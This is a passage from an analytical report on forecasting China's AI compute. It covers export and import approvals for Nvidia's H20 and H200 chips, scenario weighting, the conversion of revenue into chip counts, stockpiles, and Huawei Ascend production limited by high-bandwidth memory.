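Most of the deliveries came in the quarter to 25 October, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, adds that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

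Washington's H200 rule stayed the same throughout, so it explains neither change in deliveries.

Multiplying the probabilities of the consents gives the chance that all parties agree only if the consents are independent. For three parties that each have a 60% chance of agreeing, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If the same events sway all three, so that they always agree or refuse together, the chance is 60%. If their refusals overlap as little as possible, it is zero.

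Suppose that relations between Washington and Beijing are equally likely to be good or bad. Each party agrees 90% of the time when relations are good and 30% when they are bad. Each party still agrees 60% of the time overall, but the chance that all three agree is now 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³, or about 38%. Treating the parties' decisions as independent would give 0.6³, or about 22%, which understates the chance of sales by almost half.

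Nvidia's decisions aren't independent of Washington's. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the company stopped shipping within days of the new remote-access rule and, on the day of the announcement, created a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of a world in which "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Six days after the halt, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026) quotes President Trump saying the board did "what we wanted them to do". Huang had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, so the halt may not last.

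Beijing sometimes blocks chip purchases that Washington allows. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators barred companies from buying the chip. They may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or to bargain for a better chip.

A safer method is to estimate the consents in order, each on the assumption that the earlier parties have agreed:

chance of sales = P(Washington agrees) × P(Beijing agrees, if Washington does) × P(seller agrees, if both do)

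Illustrative values of 80%, 40% and 70% give 22%, the same as the naive calculation, but here the forecaster can check each number against evidence. The 40%, for example, should reflect how Beijing responded when Washington allowed the H20 and the H200. In both cases, Beijing held back most of the chips. Its consent can also be partial, as it was for the H200 in August, so the forecaster needs to estimate a volume as well as a probability.

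The three-consent model also affects the closing rate, because any one party can stop sales. If each consent lasts 27 months on average and the parties withdraw them independently, sales stay open for nine months on average. Shared causes make withdrawals more likely to coincide, which lengthens the open periods.

Modelling every combination of three yes-or-no consents requires eight states and 56 switching rates. Hamilton describes a similar problem in economics, where treating two kinds of regime as independent cuts the number of switching rates from twelve to four. Doing the same with three consents would cut 56 to six, but it would bring back the error of assuming that the consents are independent. With so little evidence, it is better to keep two states and define "open" by whether chips are arriving in large numbers.

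Forecasters can also make the mistake of treating each quarter's rule as independent of the last. Suppose sales are closed today and each open or closed period lasts nine months on average. The chance that sales stay closed for two years is then about 7%. Tossing a fair coin for each of the eight quarters would give only 0.4%.

### When the median almost never happens

Forecasters often publish a single middle number, usually the median, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. That number can be very misleading when the forecast mixes open and closed states.

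Suppose, for illustration, that a country will import about 50,000 H100e next year if sales are closed and about 500,000 if they are open. Imports are normally distributed in each state, with a standard deviation of 15,000 if closed and 80,000 if open. If the two states are equally likely, the median forecast is about 121,000 H100e. The chance that imports land within 20% of that figure is only about one in 2,000, because it is far outside the likely range for either state.

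The median is also unstable:

| Chance that sales are closed | Median (H100e) | Mean (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 81,000 | 270,500 |
| 50% | 121,000 | 275,000 |
| 49% | 335,000 | 279,500 |

Changing the probability by two percentage points, far less than anyone's uncertainty about policy, quadruples the median. The mean hardly moves, and it is useful for adding up expected deliveries across countries. But it predicts imports little better than the median does, since imports come within 20% of it less than 1% of the time. A forecaster who can publish only one number, rather than both states with their probabilities, should choose the midpoint of the more likely state, because imports could plausibly be near that level.

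### Weighting the B30A scenarios

In October 2025 the US government was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the processing power of its flagship B300. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much more new compute the United States would get than China in each of nine scenarios for 2026. It didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, which made sense for a report written for the people making the decision.

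The ratios assume that in 2026 American companies would make 26.1 million H100e of chips, Chinese companies would make about 0.63 million, and the United States would get three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage is 19.6 ÷ 0.63, or about 31. In the smallest export scenario, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output. Nvidia accounts for 63% of the American total, so China gains 0.26 × 0.63 × 26.1, or about 4.3 million H100e. This brings China's total to about 4.9 million and reduces the American advantage to 19.6 ÷ 4.9 = 4.0.

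That last figure assumes elastic supply, meaning that chipmakers expand output to serve China and other buyers lose nothing. With inelastic supply, every chip sold to China is one fewer for everyone else. The weights in this table are illustrative, and the compute totals follow from the report's assumptions:

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage | China's new compute (million H100e) | Illustrative weight |
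|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Banned, some smuggling, elastic supply | 11.7 | 1.7 | 28% |
| Banned, some smuggling, inelastic supply | 11.2 | 1.7 | 28% |
| Conservative exports, elastic supply | 4.0 | 4.9 | 12% |
| Conservative exports, inelastic supply | 3.3 | 4.9 | 12% |
| Baseline exports, elastic supply | 2.4 | 8.0 | 6% |
| Baseline exports, inelastic supply | 1.7 | 8.0 | 6% |
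| Aggressive exports, elastic supply | 1.6 | 12.4 | 2% |
| Aggressive exports, inelastic supply | 0.9 (China ahead by 1.1) | 12.4 | 2% |

Readers tend to supply their own probabilities when a report gives none. Freifeld's news story described the fourfold advantage as a "median scenario". The middle value of the nine scenarios is 3.3, and calling that the median assumes all nine are equally likely. Six of the nine involve exports, so equal weights would imply a 67% chance that Washington approves the chip. That 67% comes entirely from how finely the think tank divided the export cases.

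With the illustrative weights, which put 60% on a ban, the median ratio of US to Chinese compute is 11.2 and the mean ratio is 8.8. Averaging each country's compute first gives 18.5 million H100e for the United States and 3.6 million for China, a ratio of 5.1. The mean ratio is higher because the extreme ratios come from scenarios in which China gets very little compute, so a forecaster should average the compute before taking the ratio.

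On 8 December, six weeks after the report appeared, President Trump approved a different chip, the H200. IFP calculated in its follow-up report that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, while the B30A would have been over twelve times as powerful. In October, IFP had allowed that the chip might differ from the B30A's reported design but expected another chip from the Blackwell generation, whereas the H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation.

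The list had a larger gap on the Chinese side. The Institute for Progress judged that China's restrictions on American chips would probably be short-lived or shrink, because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand. A year later, Beijing was still holding back large-scale imports. Even if it had admitted all 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, they would have added only 0.6 million H100e, compared with 4.3 million in the report's smallest export scenario. Legal sales volumes in 2026 look much closer to the report's ban scenarios, even though Washington had lifted the ban on the H200.

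Forecasters can avoid some of this by defining scenarios by the amount of compute delivered instead of by named products. A scenario such as "China legally imports between 1 and 5 million H100e" covers the B30A, the H200 and any future Nvidia chip.

No list of scenarios will cover everything. Clements and Hendry point out that some breaks are essentially impossible to know about beforehand, and few people in early 2025 would have listed a licence granted in return for 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue. So the forecaster should set aside some probability for unlisted outcomes before weighting the rest. If that share is 20%, for example, every weight in the table shrinks by a fifth, and the 28% scenarios fall to 22.4%.

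The reserve needs its own wide distribution of compute. One option is to spread it between 0.6 and 12.4 million H100e so that each doubling is equally likely. China's average then rises only from 3.60 to 3.67 million, but the forecast now has a 7% chance of an outcome between 1.7 and 4.9 million, a range that had no probability under the nine scenarios. A more careful version would extend past both ends, because a war over Taiwan, for example, could cut the supply of chips to every country.

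The probability reserved for unlisted outcomes is a judgement, best checked against how often earlier lists included what happened. It should be larger for longer forecasts. If there is a 20% chance each year of an unlisted outcome, the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

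## Estimating legal chip deliveries

Each policy state in a mixture distribution needs its own estimate of how many chips will arrive. Legal imports can be hard to estimate, even though Washington's rules and Nvidia's sales are public. Washington has reopened sales to China twice, for the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, and both times far fewer chips arrived than the new policy allowed.

### From permission to installed chips

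A licensed chip has to get through six steps before it adds to a country's usable compute. The delays in this table come from the H20 and the H200, except where marked as assumptions.

| Step | Delay | Where chips drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 38 days after the H200 announcement; the H20 needed no new rule | Chips above the limits stay banned |
| Licence | Two to seven weeks to the first licences | Washington approves only some buyers |
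| Order | Days if the chips exist, months if not (assumed) | Buyers may prefer other chips |
| Import approval | About six months for the first sizeable H200 deliveries; most H20s never got it | The largest loss in both cases |
| Shipment | Weeks, including testing (assumed) | The seller may stop shipping |
| Installation | Weeks to months (assumed) | Chips may lack a building or electricity |

Two cases are too few to show that any of these delays is typical. The steps can also overlap, since a company may build chips for a market before either government approves the sale.

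Legal deliveries can't exceed the smallest of five quantities:

legal deliveries ≤ smallest of (volume cap, licensed quantity, approved imports, demand, available chips)

A forecaster should estimate all five, because the smallest may change during the forecast period.

### The H20 after the ban

The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 also covered any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data), so Nvidia couldn't avoid it with a minor redesign. In its quarterly report to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) puts the resulting charge for excess stock and purchase commitments at $4.5 billion.

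The US government agreed in mid-July 2025 to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Nvidia says the first licences were issued in August, although Fortune (2025) reported that officials began issuing them in July. The company had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to 27 July. It sold some of its H20 stock outside China, which brought a benefit of $180 million, so chips left unsold because of a ban may no longer be available when the market reopens.

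Chinese regulators were now the obstacle to H20 sales, because they had told companies not to buy the chip. In September, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products, which it had done to comply with American rules. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had said in August that H20 sales could reach $5 billion the next quarter if geopolitical problems receded, according to a second Fortune article (2025). By November, sales under the licences had come to only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's accounts (2025).

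Nvidia's H20 sales after the ban eventually totaled about $60 million. At an assumed $12,000 a chip, that is 5,000 H20s, or about 750 H100e. At the same price, its $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the ten weeks before the ban come to about 57,000 H100e, though buyers may have made some of those purchases early because they expected the restriction.

### The H200 terms and sales

The January 2026 rule offered case-by-case review only for chips exported to China from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its presumption of denial for chips sent from anywhere else. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States for testing, pay a 25% import tariff and then export them. IST says the purpose of the detour is to let the US government collect the tariff. President Trump had announced the payment in December 2025 as a 25% fee, according to a legal summary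 on JD Supra.

Nvidia reported that it couldn't pass any of the tariff on to its customers. Suppose an H200 sells for $27,000 and costs $6,750 to make, which would match the company's average gross margin of 75%. If customs officials value the chip at its sale price, the tariff adds $6,750 to the cost and the margin falls to 50%. Nvidia therefore has a reason to fill untariffed orders first when the same factories can supply both kinds.

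The volume cap is half the number of H200s that Nvidia has shipped to customers in the United States. The rule sets no time period, so the cap appears to be a running total rather than an annual allowance. It will hardly grow once US customers stop buying H200s, and IST notes that American data centres are already retiring them.

Nvidia received its first licences in February, and by May Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (2026). In July, The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing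 Reuters, reports that officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference.

Beijing's approvals were the limit that mattered, because they covered far fewer chips than the cap, the per-buyer limits or Chinese demand would have allowed. IST cites an estimate that the cap would allow just under 1 million H200s. Ten buyers with up to 100,000 each could also receive 1 million at most. *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong* (Prior, 2026) puts Chinese demand at 2 million.

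Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips to China stayed low. In the quarter to 26 July, they made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. As of August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Sales reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or 2.2% of data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report on the halt, describes the new management as markedly more cautious about China.

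### Converting revenue into H100e

Nvidia reports revenue and not chip counts, so a forecaster has to assume a price. Prior gives $27,000 per H200:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so each chip counts as one H100e. The quarter's sales therefore come to about 89,000 H100e, or 23,000 B300e. The result depends heavily on the price:

| Price per H200 | Basis | H100e |
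|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Assumed discount for large buyers | 120,000 |
| $27,000 | Prior's figure | 89,000 |
| $35,000 | Assumed premium, or other equipment in the price | 69,000 |
| $65,000 | Price in a Chinese university purchase | 37,000 |

The last row uses the wrong kind of price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes an October procurement result that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. A price that high probably includes large reseller margins, while Nvidia's revenue includes only what its direct customers pay. Street prices are better used as evidence of scarcity. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

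The estimate also depends on which chips were sold, because Kress gave the $2.4 billion figure for licensed "Hopper" products, a family that includes the H20. If every chip had been an H20 at $12,000, the revenue would represent 200,000 chips but only 30,000 H100e. An all-H20 mix is unlikely given Beijing's opposition to the chip, but even a small share of H20s would lower the H100e total.

Reported deliveries provide a rough check. Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, so 89,000 chips would require about nine such companies. Either some buyers received more, the average price was higher, or Nvidia sold some chips that stayed in Hong Kong. A range of 70,000 to 120,000 H100e is reasonable for the quarter's sales, but deliveries to the mainland may have been lower.

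### The chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November 2026, Reuters reported that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16.2 billion. (The $5.4 billion in Prior's title is an arithmetic error.) Nvidia sold less than $3.3 billion of licensed chips to China in the two quarters to October, about a fifth of the $16.2 billion.

A lower price can't explain the gap. For 600,000 chips to bring in $3.3 billion, Nvidia would have had to sell them for $5,500 each, less than the assumed production cost. Timing doesn't explain it either, because the quarter ended only 12 days before the report and Nvidia expected no licensed sales to China in the next quarter.

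The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owns most of the chips. A company normally records revenue when a buyer takes control of the goods, and until then it lists them as inventory at cost. At $6,750 each, 600,000 H200s would account for about $4 billion, well within the $31.6 billion of inventory Nvidia held on 26 July. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, mostly built for Chinese customers.

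That explanation has a weakness. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips should have needed licences and passed through the United States on the way. The tariff on 600,000 of them would have been about $4 billion, again assuming customs officials valued them at the sale price. Yet in August Nvidia described its licences as covering "small amounts" and had taken a charge of only $0.4 billion for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments. Perhaps Nvidia shipped many more chips after August, or the sources counted chips that were elsewhere.

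Server makers may also own some of the chips. Nvidia assigns revenue to regions by where its direct customer is headquartered, which may not be where the chips end up. Kress's figure for sales to China might therefore leave out H200s that a Taiwanese company bought to build servers for Chinese clients. If so, the chips would be in that company's inventory, and Nvidia would already have counted the revenue under Taiwan.

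Until someone establishes who owns the chips, a forecaster should list them separately and leave them out of China's compute stock. The choice matters because the chips amount to 600,000 H100e, a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for the compute inside China. They are also unlikely to be running. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* (2026) reports that Hong Kong lacks the electricity for them, although Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their allowances there.

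The separate Hong Kong entry can have its own probabilities. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that none of the chips reach mainland data centres in 2027, a 30% chance that 200,000 do and a 10% chance that all 600,000 do. The average is 120,000 H100e, but the most likely outcome is zero, so the forecast should keep all three outcomes. If Beijing releases some of the chips, the forecaster should move them from the Hong Kong entry to legal imports. Adding Nvidia's later sales to China as well could count the same chips twice.

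### Common errors

Forecasters overestimate deliveries most when they count an export cap as chips delivered. The cap on H200s allowed nearly 1 million chips, but Nvidia's $3.3 billion of sales represents at most about 122,000 chips at $27,000 each. A forecast based on the cap would have been about eight times too high, and one that treated the cap as an annual allowance would repeat the error every year.

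Forecasts that count chips from the announcement date count them too early. The first sizeable H200 deliveries came about eight months after the announcement. The world's compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so after an eight-month delay, a batch's share of the world total is only 54% as large as it would have been at the announcement. Developers also go without the chips for those eight months, which matters for any estimate of when a country's developers will reach a particular capability.

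A forecast that ignores demand can be too high or too low. If Chinese chips improve, buyers may want fewer H200s than both governments allow, and raising the cap would then have no effect. In late 2026, buyers wanted more than the governments allowed. Server prices had tripled in a year, so weak demand can't explain the low deliveries. Prior's demand estimate of 2 million chips at $27,000 each comes to $54 billion. Jensen Huang had estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025 if Nvidia could offer competitive products, though he was lobbying for permission to sell them.

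Unmet demand also moves to chips that need no licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. Assuming each card is equivalent to 0.1 to 0.3 H100e, the order comes to 300,000 to 900,000 H100e. Even the low figure is more than twice Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in the two quarters to October, but it counts orders rather than deliveries, and Beijing could hold back the cards as it did the H200s.

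## Estimating stockpiles and domestic chip production

Buyers order some foreign chips early because they expect a ban, as well as because they need computing power. This raises legal imports before the rule and lowers them afterwards. Chinese companies have also stockpiled memory, dies and chipmaking machines, and Huawei has built many of its AI chips from foreign parts. A forecast of Chinese chip production therefore has to start with the stockpiles.

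### Buying early and waiting

Tariff threats produce the same behaviour, and economists have better data on them. In the 1990s Congress decided every summer whether to renew China's normal tariff rates, and always renewed them. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) found that imports from China rose in the months before the decision and fell after each renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the threatened tariff change, so a threatened rise of 30 percentage points would go with a swing of about 19%. Importers reacted this strongly even though, by the paper's estimate, they saw only a 3.2% chance of non-renewal each year.

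That probability depends on the model, because the economists inferred it from the size of the rush. An earlier draft, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), put it at about 6%. In the draft's model, each shipment has a fixed cost, so importers place a few large orders a year and hold stock in between. When a tariff is threatened, they bring the next order forward if the expected saving exceeds the extra storage cost. In the simulations, imports start to rise only two or three months before the decision, peak in the last month and then drop sharply, even though the tariff is never imposed.

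Chip buyers expecting an export ban have a stronger motive to buy early than importers expecting a tariff, because importers can still buy after a tariff by paying more, while a ban may leave no lawful seller at any price. Buying early also costs less for chips than for most goods, because a company can use the chips immediately instead of storing them.

The theory of investment under uncertainty seems to point the other way. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argues that a company should make an irreversible investment now only if delay would cost more than the expected loss from investing by mistake. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) call the benefit of holding off the option value of waiting.

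*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the company should wait unless its only chance to build is now.

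An expected ban reduces the value of waiting to build. If there is a chance b that a new rule forbids the factory next year, waiting is worth (1 − b) × $386, which is less than the $300 from building now once b passes 22%. By contrast, a Chinese company that thinks Washington will soon allow a better chip has a reason to put off buying the current one.

### Misreading a rush

A hypothetical country normally imports 10,000 H100e a month. If its buyers double their orders in the three months before a decision on a ban, they bring forward 30,000 H100e of purchases.

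| | Three months before the decision | Twelve months after it |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of a ban | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Forecast that extrapolates the rush | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Outcome if the government decides against a ban | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Outcome if the ban arrives | 60,000 | 0 |

Extrapolating from the rush to import chips before the ban overstates later imports by a factor of 2.7, even if the ban never comes. Forecasters who assume the shortfall starts on the date of the ban place it too early. The country holds three months of extra chips, so its total stock falls behind the no-ban path only in the fourth month.

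Real rushes are harder to measure because orders and deliveries diverge. Chinese companies reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* puts the previous year's average at about $4.27 billion a quarter. Four quarters of orders at $16 billion each would have totalled $64 billion, or about 800,000 H100e at $12,000 per H20. Nvidia delivered $4.6 billion in the ten weeks before the licence requirement and about $60 million afterwards.

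Deliveries before the ban were nearly $6 billion a quarter, more than a third above the previous year's average, while orders had almost quadrupled. The licence requirement ended the rush before Nvidia had filled most of the orders. By August 2025, Fortune reported, the company had left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter.

Fear of a ban explains only part of the extra demand. According to a Nikkei Asia report carried by KrASIA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been preparing for a ban since 2024 and had asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May. But the release of DeepSeek's models had also set off a surge in Chinese demand for compute that winter. A forecaster therefore can't treat every order above the old average as one that would otherwise have come later.

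### What China stockpiled

The first well-documented rush came in 2023, for the A800 and H800, the weakened chips that Nvidia sold to Chinese companies after the first controls. According to Fortune (2023), the buyers wanted the chips for their large language models and feared tighter restrictions. Data Center Dynamics reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Only $1 billion of that was for delivery in 2023, including about 100,000 A800s (some 32,000 H100e), and the other $4 billion was for 2024. The October 2023 rule ended sales of both chips before the 2024 deliveries, so the companies got much less compute than $5 billion would have bought.

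Chinese buyers accumulated far more in the next two years:

| Item | Quantity | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| H20 chips, to April 2025 | About 1.5 million, or nearly $18 billion at $12,000 each | About 220,000 H100e |
| Logic dies that TSMC made for Huawei | 2.9 million | Up to 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs |
| Foreign HBM stacks | 13 million | Up to 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs |
| Chipmaking machines that Huawei bought in 2024 | $7.3 billion | Production capacity for years |

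The H20 total counts every chip delivered, and companies would have bought most of them even without the threat of export restrictions. The total is about a third of the 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The parts could supply more processing power than the finished chips. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM and has about 0.76 H100e of processing power. If Huawei had turned all the TSMC dies into 910Cs, they would have provided 1.1 million H100e, five times the H20 total.

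*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is the source of the figures for dies, memory and machines, and traces how Huawei got all three. Huawei obtained the dies through shell companies, in breach of US controls. IFP's *The H20 Problem* gives a lower figure for the dies, over two million.

Most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China imported was legal when it crossed the border. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month, 61% of the 11.4 million it sent in all. Washington and the press had signalled the restriction for months. An event list for forecasting should therefore record the compliance date as well as the date a rule takes effect.

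Chipmaking machines are the hardest part of the record to convert into compute. Huawei went from spending almost nothing on them in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024. When Washington restricts a machine, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies place rush orders with Japanese and Dutch suppliers in the meantime. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it. Washington didn't, but CXMT kept the machines. They aren't used up the way a stock of memory is, so they belong in the estimate of future capacity.

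### When the parts run out

The date on which a stockpile runs out is its size divided by the rate of use. Epoch AI, in a 2026 report on Huawei, estimates that between late 2024 and the end of 2025 the stockpile supplied about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four HBM stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs:

300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8 = 6.08 million stacks

That is 434,000 stacks a month over an assumed 14 months. At that rate, 13 million stacks would last 30 months from November 2024, until spring 2027. But Epoch AI assumes that only 80% of the memory went to Huawei and that a fifth of the finished packages fail. On those assumptions, Huawei had 10.4 million stacks and used 543,000 a month, so they lasted 19 months, until June 2026. Smuggled memory in 2025 saved enough stacks for another 150,000 chips, which moves the date to about the end of August. The two ordinary assumptions about sharing and waste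 bring the date forward by almost a year, which is more than most errors in the size of the stockpile would move it.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. They count 507,000 Ascends produced in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all those chips used memory from the stockpile, and Epoch AI's two assumptions hold, Huawei would have had only about 0.6 million stacks left at the end of 2025. The forecasts differ mainly over how much of the 2024 output used stockpiled memory.

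The same method works for dies. If every 2024 chip was a 910B with one die, Huawei used:

507,000 + 152,000 + 2 × 653,000 = 1.97 million dies

That leaves about 0.94 million of the TSMC dies, enough to last until August 2026 at the 2025 rate. If a fifth of the packages fail, the dies last only until March 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected them to run out within nine months. Dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, extend the supply.

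Huawei made about 60% more Ascend chips in 2025, the first full year of the December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), than in 2024. Forecasts that expected the control to reduce output immediately were early by about a year and a half. A forecast for 2027 should assume that the stockpile of foreign HBM has run out, although nobody outside Huawei has confirmed this.

### Output as the smaller of two limits

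A chip needs both dies and memory, so the scarcer one determines output:

chips = packaging yield × smaller of (usable dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Patel and colleagues' forecasts show which limit applied:

| Year | Ascends that the dies would allow | Ascends that the HBM would allow | Forecast output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,175,000 | 805,000 | 805,000 |
| 2026, with no foreign HBM | Over 5 million | 250,000–300,000 | 250,000–300,000 |

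CXMT was expected to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Because memory would limit production that year, every eight extra stacks would add a chip, while extra dies would add none. Reversing the HBM control would therefore matter far more than most changes to chip sales. With enough memory, 5 million 910Cs would provide the equivalent of 3.8 million H100s (H100e), compared with about 0.2 million H100e from the 250,000 chips. Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM control in trade talks, and a forecaster should treat that change as a separate policy state.

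The formula has a weakness, which is that a designer can change the recipe. Patel and colleagues noted that Huawei could use slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then split its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, into two versions. The 950PR uses a slower, more plentiful memory and handles the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, which needs less bandwidth. The 950DT gets the scarce HBM. Epoch AI adds up the supply by memory source, and the H100e column here applies its method to its chip counts:

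| Chip | Memory source | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 868,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, under 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Epoch AI expects 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, close to the 250,000–300,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast a year earlier. The larger total comes from the redesign and foreign memory. The 950PR is probably less useful than its share of the total suggests, because it has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C.

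Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip output, which puts the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100e. Estimates should count each finished chip once. For example, an Ascend with a Taiwanese die and smuggled Korean memory counts as Chinese output when Huawei completes it, and its parts don't also count as smuggled chips.

Forecasters often misjudge how soon new factory capacity yields finished chips. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become a finished chip, so if capacity rises steadily, only about 86,000 of the wafers started in 2026 would be finished that year, plus a smaller number started in late 2025. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 would give 360,000. Epoch AI found that correcting for the gradual rise and the production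 delay cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of the uncorrected figure.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as the domestic supply would raise that share to 11%, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because it would cost over $40 billion. By then the limit will be moving from memory to the chips themselves, because Nvidia will get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from 2.7 times in 2026. A rough calculation for 2030 that assumes very fast growth in Chinese memory gives 12 to 18 million H100e.

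### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so the forecasts can only be compared with later estimates.

| Forecaster | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | None given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Under 1 million |
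| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, presented 800,000 chips as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Within months, 800,000 was the standard figure. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000–300,000 for 2026. If this is a mistake, it made the high case look more extreme than it was.

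The official estimate may have covered only chips made wholly in China. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, relied on a reported target of 400,000 chips and warned that actual output might fall short. Both forecasts focused on what Chinese factories could make and missed the chips Huawei could assemble from parts it already had.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data on memory production, so their agreement on about 800,000 is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would be. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's median, but Huawei's figure is a target rather than a count of deliveries.

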